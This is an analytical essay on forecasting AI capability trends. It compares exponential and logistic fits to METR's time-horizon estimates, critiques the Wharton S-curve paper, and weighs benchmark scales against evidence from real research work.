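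Suppose that the best AI model has a time horizon of 5 hours, and that horizons doubled every four months when they were still very short. An exponential curve, which has no ceiling, can pass through this point, and so can logistic curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 hours.

| Months from now | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| -24 | 4.93 minutes | 4.71 minutes | 4.69 minutes |
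| -12 | 39.2 minutes | 37.7 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
| 0 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 12 | 30 hours | 39 hours | 40 hours |
| 24 | 77 hours | 243 hours | 320 hours |
| 36 | 96 hours | 720 hours | 2,560 hours |

The three curves differ by only about 5% over the past, however far back the record goes, but three years ahead the highest forecast is 27 times the lowest.

The time left until the inflection point is:

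t0 = ln(L/h - 1) / k

With a doubling time of four months, k is about 0.173 per month. The inflection point is then 17 months away if the ceiling is 100 hours and 31 months away if it is 1,000.

A forecaster could try to estimate the ceiling from how much growth has already slowed. Since the relative growth rate is k(1 - h/L), the current doubling time would be about 4.2 months under the 100-hour ceiling and 4.02 months under the 1,000-hour ceiling. To tell the two ceilings apart, she would have to measure a difference of about six days, but the confidence interval for METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days.

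In principle, three exact readings at equal intervals are enough to calculate the ceiling. If u1, u2 and u3 are the reciprocals of the readings (1/h), then:

1/L = (u1·u3 - u2²) / (u1 + u3 - 2·u2)

The unrounded readings for the past two years in the 100-hour column give a ceiling of exactly 100 hours. If the middle reading is 5% too high, the formula gives 30 hours. If it is about 2% too low, an error of 45 seconds, the top of the fraction falls to zero and the three readings fit an exponential curve with no ceiling. According to a March 2026 analysis by METR, its real estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. Plotting many models averages out some of this error, but METR tests them all on the same tasks, so a few odd tasks can shift several estimates at once.

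### The Wharton S-curve

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, which includes the Wharton business school, argued that the bend was already visible. Theirs is the paper that Scott Alexander ranks first among wrongly identified S-curves. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that METR counted as the most advanced of their time. The list starts with GPT-2 and ends with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. They fitted this curve to the time horizons:

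h = γ · σ(δ1 · d + δ2)

Here d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ1 and δ2 set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They objected that METR's original paper discussed an S-curve only informally, in an appendix, and treated an inflection point as far off.

The curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the date implies a low ceiling. On METR's original set of tasks, o3, released seven weeks before that date, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released five weeks after it, had a horizon of 109 minutes. The horizon at the inflection point would then be about 100 minutes, so the ceiling should be roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

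Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and the estimates. The error was 27.37 for the S-curve and 339.93 for METR's exponential. The size of these figures suggests that they are in squared minutes, in which case the S-curve would typically have missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

Most of the S-curve's large apparent advantage comes from measuring errors in minutes. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 200 seconds instead of 2, a hundred times too long. The error is 3.3 minutes, or about 11 when squared. If the same curve puts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 30% above its estimate of 173 minutes, the error is 52 minutes, or about 2,700 when squared. The best fit in minutes can therefore be far off for the early models as long as it passes close to the last few. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the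 horizons, where GPT-2's hundredfold error counts about 300 times as much as the 30% error.

Growth in minutes seemed to slow over the last few models. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, and o3 in April, the best horizon rose by 38 minutes in seven weeks. Over the next seven months it rose by 79 minutes, about half as fast. But METR's confidence interval was 48 to 165 minutes for o3 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With intervals that wide, the slowdown could easily be noise.

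Least squares works best when all the measurements are about equally uncertain, which favors fitting the curve to the logarithms of METR's time horizons rather than to the horizons in minutes. METR's errors grow with the horizon, from about a second for the weakest models to hours for the strongest, and taking logarithms makes them more nearly equal. The drawback is that a fit on logarithms gives GPT-2 as much weight as the newest model, and someone who wants to know whether progress is slowing now has little reason to care about GPT-2.

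Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not fair", because they and METR minimised different kinds of error. They also measured each curve's accuracy on the same AI models they had used to fit it. A curve with more adjustable values has an advantage there, and the S-curve has three while the exponential has two.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues agree that data alone cannot settle which curve is right, so they also offer an explanation of why progress might flatten. They divide a model's ability into a base, which comes from ordinary training, and an improvement that reasoning training adds:

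h = γ1 · b · (1 + γ2 · r)

The base ability b and the reasoning ability r depend on the release date, and r is zero for models without reasoning training. The values γ1 and γ2 set how much each part contributes. Because the parts multiply, the same gain in reasoning adds more in a model with a stronger base.

Ge and colleagues propose that base ability grew exponentially while developers scaled up data and model size, then levelled off because further scaling cost too much. In their account, reasoning training arrived just in time to keep the total rising. A chart of the total would look like one steady exponential, although two S-curves produced it. If they are right, someone who extends METR's line is assuming that another breakthrough of similar size will arrive when reasoning levels off. Ge and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable given the past decade, but not safe.

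They tried three kinds of curve for base ability (b) and reasoning (r). S-curves had the lowest mean squared error, at 203.69, followed by splines (flexible curves) at 511.80 and exponentials at 2,874.67. In the S-curve version, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

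This is hard to reconcile with the simple S-curve in the same paper. In that curve the fastest growth was over by June 2025, whereas in the two-part model reasoning keeps speeding up for another year. Both use data from the same 15 AI models. The simple curve fits better by the paper's measure, although Ge and colleagues prefer the two-part model as an explanation.

They support the explanation with a theorem about n technologies whose effects multiply:

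f(x) = σ(x - α) · σ(x - 2α) · ... · σ(x - nα)

Here x is time, and each of the n factors is an S-curve with its inflection point α after the one before, where α is at least 2. Before any factor has levelled off, they all grow together and the product grows like exp(n·x). Each time a factor levels off, the growth rate drops by about 1. With two factors and α set to 4, for example, the growth rate is close to 2 at the start, 1 halfway between the two inflection points, and 0.02 four units of time after the second. The theorem bounds the product at every stage. Once the last factor has passed its inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so fewer than two doublings remain.

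The proof is sound, but the flattening follows almost directly from the assumptions. If every technology has a ceiling and there are only n of them, their product must have a ceiling too. The theorem cannot rule out another technology, and Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether one will arrive.

The theorem also describes growth that slows throughout, because each factor's relative growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's estimates show growth speeding up. The formula Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can accelerate for a time because the 1 in its brackets lets reasoning add almost nothing at first and later become a large multiplier. The theorem leaves out the 1, so it poorly describes the period they wanted to explain.

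Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that nobody has validated the assumption that abilities multiply, and that two components are too few. Their stated aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential progress plausible. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

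### METR's estimates after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The first evidence against a ceiling of about 200 minutes predates the Wharton paper. On 19 December 2025, METR added an estimate of 289 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. The Wharton paper, by Ge and colleagues, is dated 9 February 2026 but does not include this model. The estimate alone could not have refuted their curve, because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

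In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes, with a narrower interval of 170 to 729. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models had not changed, but the revised estimates made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster.

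| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the full record on the new tasks still relies on old estimates for them.

In both columns, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later. A single logistic curve cannot produce this pattern, because its doubling time can only lengthen. Neither can a single exponential, because its doubling time never changes. A series of S-curves or faster-than-exponential growth could produce it. Part of the speed-up may come from the uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found, because the best models passed through its easy stretch, between about 3 and 30 minutes, in 2023 and 2024.

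Other measures partly support the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace. A forecaster looking for a slowdown has the same problem, because she needs enough data from both before and after the change.

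The curve looked much steeper after METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, with an estimated time horizon of about 14.5 hours. Lee pointed out that this was twice the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

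Within two weeks METR had found a mistake in its analysis. Its software included a penalty that made each model's success curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, which succeeds at most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated time horizon was too long. For weak models, it was too short. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 11 hours and 59 minutes.

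METR went on to test how much other reasonable choices would have changed this estimate.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| First estimate | About 14.5 hours |
| After correcting the penalty | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only unpublished tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
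| Using only unpublished tasks and adjusting for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Counting more successes lowers the model's horizon by three hours here, though it would be expected to raise the score. The model occasionally fails at very easy tasks, and the logistic formula gives such failures almost no probability for a model this strong. To allow for them, the software fits a shallower curve, which moves the 50% point beyond most of the tasks. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper and brings the 50% point back down.

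The adjustment for human times lowers the estimate because, when researchers measure many tasks imprecisely, the longest measured times are likely to be overestimates. A model that solves those tasks then gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. METR made this adjustment by adding extra random error to the task lengths, seeing how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. It warns that the result is very uncertain.

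Most of the gap between published and unpublished tasks comes from a handful of machine-learning optimisation problems, which Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. METR thinks this mainly shows how far a few tasks can move one estimate. The gap might suggest that the model had seen some answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

Most of these changes affect the newest models far more than the older ones, so the true curve may well rise less steeply at its end than METR's chart does. That gives some support to doubts about the acceleration. But the Wharton ceiling is still too low, because even METR's lowest adjusted estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than five hours.

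When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. None of those tasks took a person more than 30 hours, so METR could no longer tell a very strong model from an even stronger one. The notice came two months before the two-part Wharton forecast was due to separate from METR's exponential. METR's existing tasks therefore could not have shown with much confidence whether growth continued or reached a plateau in the period that mattered most to that forecast.

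METR added longer tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence on public models. The leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes these figures from the news site The Information. The same models did worse than people on work that calls for judgment.

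A working week of 40 hours is about 12 times the ceiling implied by the simple Wharton S-curve. The two-part model also did badly, because it followed METR's original exponential until July and then flattened. Even the original exponential was too low, reaching only about nine and a half hours by November 2026 if it started from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes and doubled every seven months. These comparisons are rough because the task sets differ, but not rough enough to explain errors this large.

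A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had already estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) would take up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets and they could no longer increase it faster than their total computing power. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

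This doesn't rule out a higher ceiling. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and the ceiling is 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. With an early doubling time of 3.6 months, the inflection point would be about 16 months away, and the growth rate would have fallen by only 4% so far.

### Four curves that fit equally well

Past data that fit an S-curve can also fit curves that bend the other way. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests this with a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it using the data. The Bayesian model estimates every AI model's ability and every task's difficulty together, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for models and benchmarks. Unlike METR's own formula, it allows two tasks that take a person equally long to differ in difficulty.

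The essay then fits four curves for how ability might change over time. Linear growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and quadratic growth makes the horizon grow faster than exponentially. A power law can make it grow faster or slower than exponentially, depending on a value estimated from the data. A saturating curve has a ceiling. All four curves fitted the Time Horizon 1.1 results about equally well and had similar scores for predicting data left out of the fit, but their forecasts diverged.

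| Growth in ability | Date when the 50% horizon reaches one month | Date when it reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Some forecasters use a horizon of about 125 human years as the point at which AI could take over programming completely. The linear and quadratic forecasts differ by only ten months at the one-month horizon, but by more than two and a half years at the 125-year horizon. Even the linear forecast has a 95% range from June 2031 to October 2033, which is too narrow because the analysis treats human task times as exact.

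The saturating curve in this essay also differs from the Wharton one. It puts a ceiling on ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so the horizon's growth slows long before the horizon nears its limit. Ge and colleagues put the ceiling on the horizon itself. A critic who says AI progress follows an S-curve could mean either curve, and the two give different dates.

The power law's fitted value implied growth faster than exponential, and the data did not support slower growth within that family of curves. This is some evidence against a gradual slowdown during the period covered, but not against a sudden one later, which is why the saturating curve could still fit. The essay also fits a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date. The estimate of that date stayed almost exactly where the starting assumptions had put it, so the data contained no useful information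 about it.

A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the earlier years badly. He expected exponential or slightly faster growth to fit the whole period best. The essay's author then refitted all four curves to the combined data, and their scores moved even closer together. But the longer record has a visible kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in mid-2024, and no single smooth curve fits it well. The author considered fitting two straight lines that meet around the time of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but did not do so.

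They also disagreed about horizons at 80% reliability. The author calculated in the essay that METR's horizons were about ten times too long, because hard tasks of a given length pull the average success rate down more than easy ones push it up. For the latest model in the comparison, METR's estimate was 42 minutes and the essay's was about 5. The METR researcher answered that METR's curves already include this effect, because METR fits them to all the tasks of each length, easy and hard. The author conceded that the essay had misdescribed METR's method, but kept the lower estimate.

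A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the essay had mistaken errors in the human times for real differences in difficulty. Researchers had guessed the times for many of the longest tasks, and the essay treated those guesses as measurements. The dispute affects the level of the curve more than its shape. Under linear growth, switching between the essay's two definitions of 80% reliability moves the date for one-month tasks from February 2029 to October 2030.

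### Errors in the human times

In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the length of the rest. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses come within a factor of four.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check estimated how this uncertainty affects the time horizons, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The analysis accounted for tasks with few human attempts, failed attempts, and tasks that nobody completed. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that some people fail is probably harder than the successful times suggest. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

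The doubling time is more stable because it depends only on ratios between horizons. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles. The line on the logarithmic chart moves up, but its slope stays the same. An error changes the slope only if it is larger for long tasks than for short ones.

ErnestScribbler identified one error of this kind but could not test it without more data from METR. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks would be too short, and so would the horizons of the newest models. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on METR's newer tasks rose from 3.5 minutes to 320 in 32 months, doubling about every five months. If the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 were twice as long, the doubling time would be 4.3 months. If the time estimates for the longest tasks were instead too long, progress would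 look faster than it was.

A reliable doubling time also can't settle whether progress is exponential or follows an S-curve, because it is an average over the whole period. In the example with a ceiling of 100 hours, the doubling time would lengthen only from 4.2 months to 5 over the next nine months, while the horizon rose from 5 hours to 20. A 10% error in the average would be harmless for many purposes, but it would be twice as large as the slowdown up to the point where the horizon reached 5 hours.

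## What the curves measure, and whether they reflect real work

Whether AI progress looks exponential or flat depends partly on the scale. METR's estimates for recent models rise steeply when plotted in hours but follow a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. On a benchmark with a maximum score, the same models would eventually cluster near the top.

### One set of models on three scales

Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and each model scores 14 points higher on the ECI than the one before and has a time horizon ten times as long. Epoch AI's formula gives the scores these models would get on ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.21 and 0.08, respectively).

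| Year | ECI | Time horizon | ARC-AGI score | WeirdML score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 118 | 18 seconds | 0.3% | 10% |
| 1 | 132 | 3 minutes | 5.7% | 26% |
| 2 | 146 | 30 minutes | 53.1% | 51% |
| 3 | 160 | 5 hours | 95.5% | 76% |
| 4 | 174 | 50 hours | 99.8% | 91% |

Progress is linear on the ECI, exponential in the time horizon and S-shaped on ARC-AGI. In the last year, the time horizon grows by 45 hours and the model's failures on ARC-AGI fall from about one puzzle in 22 to one in 400. But the ARC-AGI score rises by only 4 points, after rising by 42 the year before, so someone who followed only that score would think progress had almost stopped. The slowdown on WeirdML is much gentler because its curve has a lower slope, which spreads the models out along it.

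*BRIDGE* (2026) helps explain why the ECI and the time horizon have different shapes. It estimates the difficulty of METR's tasks from AI results, using a method like Epoch AI's, and compares it with the time people need. Each extra unit of difficulty goes with about 2.26 times as much human time, so five units separate a one-minute task from a one-hour task, and another five separate that from a 58-hour task. If a line of models gains the same number of units every year, its time horizon will grow exponentially.

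OpenAI's models are a real example of progress looking different on two scales. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has proposed that developers track log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the value then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. Over part of the same period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5.

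Log-perplexity did not reflect this progress because it measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and most of the gains came from later stages such as reasoning training. A forecaster who relied on it in 2025 could have reported a plateau. Log-perplexity has since improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, although the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which values, so even an accurate forecast of log-perplexity would not have shown what the models could do.

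### Whether any scale has equal units

Nguyen and Fithian cite an August 2026 essay by Gregory Lewis among the critiques of METR's chart. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. Degrees Celsius are equal units, so a rise from 20°C to 30°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 30°C to 40°C. Judging whether AI progress has sped up or slowed down also requires a scale with equal units. Lewis thinks existing measures can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

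The ECI looks like such a scale because a ten-point gain always has the same effect in Epoch AI's formula, which assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve. Other S-shaped functions could fit the scores about as well but would put different distances between the models. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where nobody can show that the step from 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as the step from 130 to 145.

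The benchmarks have changed along with the models. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and that many of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Around the same time, developers began training models to reason. He suspects that the acceleration Epoch AI found in 2024 could partly come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. WeirdML separates models less sharply and showed no acceleration, which fits his explanation but is far from proof.

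Lewis doubts that each extra hour represents an equal gain in ability, because the time a person needs for a task rises steeply with its difficulty. A child can work out a multiplication from the 12 times table in seconds but might need weeks with a textbook to answer one question from a doctoral exam. Few people would conclude that a doctoral student who can answer it quickly is thousands of times better at mathematics than the child. In the estimates Lewis uses, the time horizon rises from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If equal amounts of time represented equal amounts of ability, that step would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI that led to Opus 4.5.

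The best defence of the time horizon as a measure is that employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be about twice as valuable. Lewis accepts that this gives the measure a little support. But a model with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task may not be able to do a day's work, and its economic value also depends on how people use it.

His argument poses a problem for the size reading of a look-back forecast, which is that about as much change will happen again. Over the four years in the table, the imaginary models gained 56 ECI points and about 50 hours of time horizon. If they gain another 50 hours over the next four years, they will reach 100 hours. If they gain another 56 ECI points and the relationship between the two scales holds, they will reach 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Each outcome repeats the past four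 years' change on one of the scales, so a forecaster has to choose a scale to say which outcome she expects. The surprise reading does not have this problem because it isn't about amounts of change.

The S-curve objection is just as exposed, since an inflection point exists only on a particular scale. Taking the logarithm of the logistic function gives:

log h = log L - log(1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

This curve's growth slows from the start, so it has no inflection point. Changing the scale can also create an inflection point. If the time horizon h grows exponentially and METR's slope β is 1, the chance of completing a task of fixed length T is h / (h + T), which follows a logistic curve over time. A critic who says that AI passed its inflection point in 2025 therefore has to specify the scale.

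Some claims about AI progress don't depend on the scale used to measure it. If new models could do nothing that older models could not, progress would be flat on every measure that ranks them correctly. People also don't need to agree on a unit of capability to check a prediction that AI will complete a particular kind of project by 2030. But the forecaster needs a scale to arrive at that date, and extending a straight line on one scale will give a different date from extending a straight line on another.

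METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing it with a flexible curve, which they fitted to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily for shorter and longer tasks. In the imaginary example, going from 3 to 30 minutes takes 14 ECI points, the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but on METR's real tasks the first step is much easier.

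Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's formula did, on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so it matters more for the history of the trend than for the newest models.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured time horizons have grown exponentially. They plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and after they adjusted the units, the plot matched METR's chart almost perfectly. METR's line may therefore track ability better than it tracks the length of tasks AI can complete. They warn that tasks longer than those METR had at the time could include another easy stretch, or a hard one. In an easy stretch, a small improvement in the models could move the horizon from a week to a month, and in a hard stretch the horizon could stall while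 the models kept improving.

### How well AI does real work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues say the tasks usually require much less context than a task in the middle of a larger project. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin repeats other differences that METR has acknowledged: a computer can score every task, none involves working with or against other agents, and few carry a heavy penalty for mistakes. An AI system with a 12-hour horizon on these tasks could be much less useful in an office, where instructions are vague and one error may spoil a colleague's work.

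Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models misread what they see. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October coding agents completed, without help, 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. By type of task, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents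 often needed close supervision, because work that appeared finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a model safety report published in October, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research process as a whole. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmarks with those he estimated from company data on real work, both at 80% success. He made the projections on METR's scale, using the ECI scores of the companies' models. They were 33 times as long as the real-work estimates for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also projected a horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable model available from any company on 1 September 2026. That was 133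 times the real-work estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which puts those estimates at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Placing the two groups of tasks at 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the geometric middle of each range, and fitting METR's formula to the October results gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure. The 50% horizon is about 2 hours 13 minutes, one-eighteenth of the working week that METR estimated for the leading models in November. The gap is large at both levels of reliability, but noticeably larger at 80%.

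One of three objections Naam lists to his own comparison is that the ECI may not be the best measure. His projections depend on converting ECI scores into hours, and METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Errors in the conversion could change the ratios a lot, but even if they made the projected horizons three times too long, the OpenAI projection would still be 11 times too long.

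Another objection is that Anthropic may be so far ahead that OpenAI's and Google's data are a poor guide to the best AI in use. Such a lead could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare one company's work with the best model from any company. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's models with that company's own results.

The last objection is that real assignments may include some that nobody could finish as described, whereas people at METR completed every task in the original set at least once. If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, regardless of length, the rough fit would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the possible ones instead of 16. If a fifth were impossible, it would give 44 minutes. Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain most of it.

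In its November update, METR also tested models on work that a computer cannot easily grade. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Reasoning training relies on checkable answers, so it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research question, where the result may take months to appear and experts may disagree about it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed these tests and was not surprised by the results.

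Even small error rates matter in long jobs. If a job has 20 steps and every step has to succeed, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish 54% of such jobs. At 99% it will finish 82%. An improvement from 97% to 99% would look like flattening on a benchmark, even though it would make the model much more useful.

Retrying a task does not always help, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if METR's formula were right and each attempt were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data should have consisted entirely of successes or entirely of failures. The actual figure was 83%.

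### How fast real work is improving

None of this shows that AI's ability to do real work is growing slowly. If the real horizon is 33 times shorter than the projected one, and both double every 3.6 months (METR's latest estimate), the gap is about five doublings. The real horizon would then reach each length about 18 months later than projected, and a forecaster who ignored the gap would still get the growth rate right.

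Witkin, a critic of METR's chart, writes that models have much shorter horizons when METR requires 80% success, but improve at a similar rate. Marcus, another critic, says in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 80% chart has the same general shape as the 50% chart, with much lower performance. Both were writing about METR's tasks, and growth in real work could be different.

Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did. A widening gap would challenge the forecasts more than a constant one, because it would mean that benchmarks exaggerate the speed of progress as well as its level. Four months is a short period, but OpenAI's published rates go back to March. The horizons in the table come from fitting METR's formula to the rates for both months.

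| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, which is slower than METR's latest estimate but faster than its original estimate of seven months. At the rate it grew, the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. The two differ because agents improved most on longer tasks. Their success rate now falls more gently as tasks get longer, which raises the 50% horizon a lot, but they still fail too many short tasks for the 80% horizon to rise much.

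Naam's claim of a widening gap therefore has some support at 80% reliability, the level he made it for, and much less at 50%. The 80% figures are also less certain, because they use results on tasks of two hours or more to estimate success on tasks that take minutes. The 50% horizon is the relevant measure of how much agents can attempt under supervision, but even 80% reliability is too low for work that nobody will check.

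Changes in the mix of tasks could distort both trends. OpenAI warns that researchers may have given agents different work as the models improved, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Suppose half the tasks were monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and half were writing code to run finished models, where they succeed 25% of the time. The average would be 52%. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the tasks, the average would rise to about 66% even if the agents hadn't improved. If researchers instead started delegating harder tasks, the average would understate the agents' improvement.

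The companies' internal benchmark indexes show no slowdown. The same article reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has estimated for the best models since late 2024. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index has been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). That figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

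METR cautions that the Anthropic index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Lewis's argument also applies, since "1.9 times as fast" means little unless a point on the index represents the same gain in 2026 as in 2024. These indexes are good evidence that models are still improving quickly at the kind of work in benchmarks, but weaker evidence about work that depends on judgment.

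Hardly anyone has measured a growth rate for that kind of work. METR's test of evaluation design can't provide one yet, because its result was zero and a forecaster can't calculate a growth rate from zero. If a few designs were useful next year, she would know that models had improved, but she would need at least one more result to estimate how fast.

METR has also tried measuring progress in money, which avoids some of the problems with both scores and hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, including the cost of time spent on ideas that fail.

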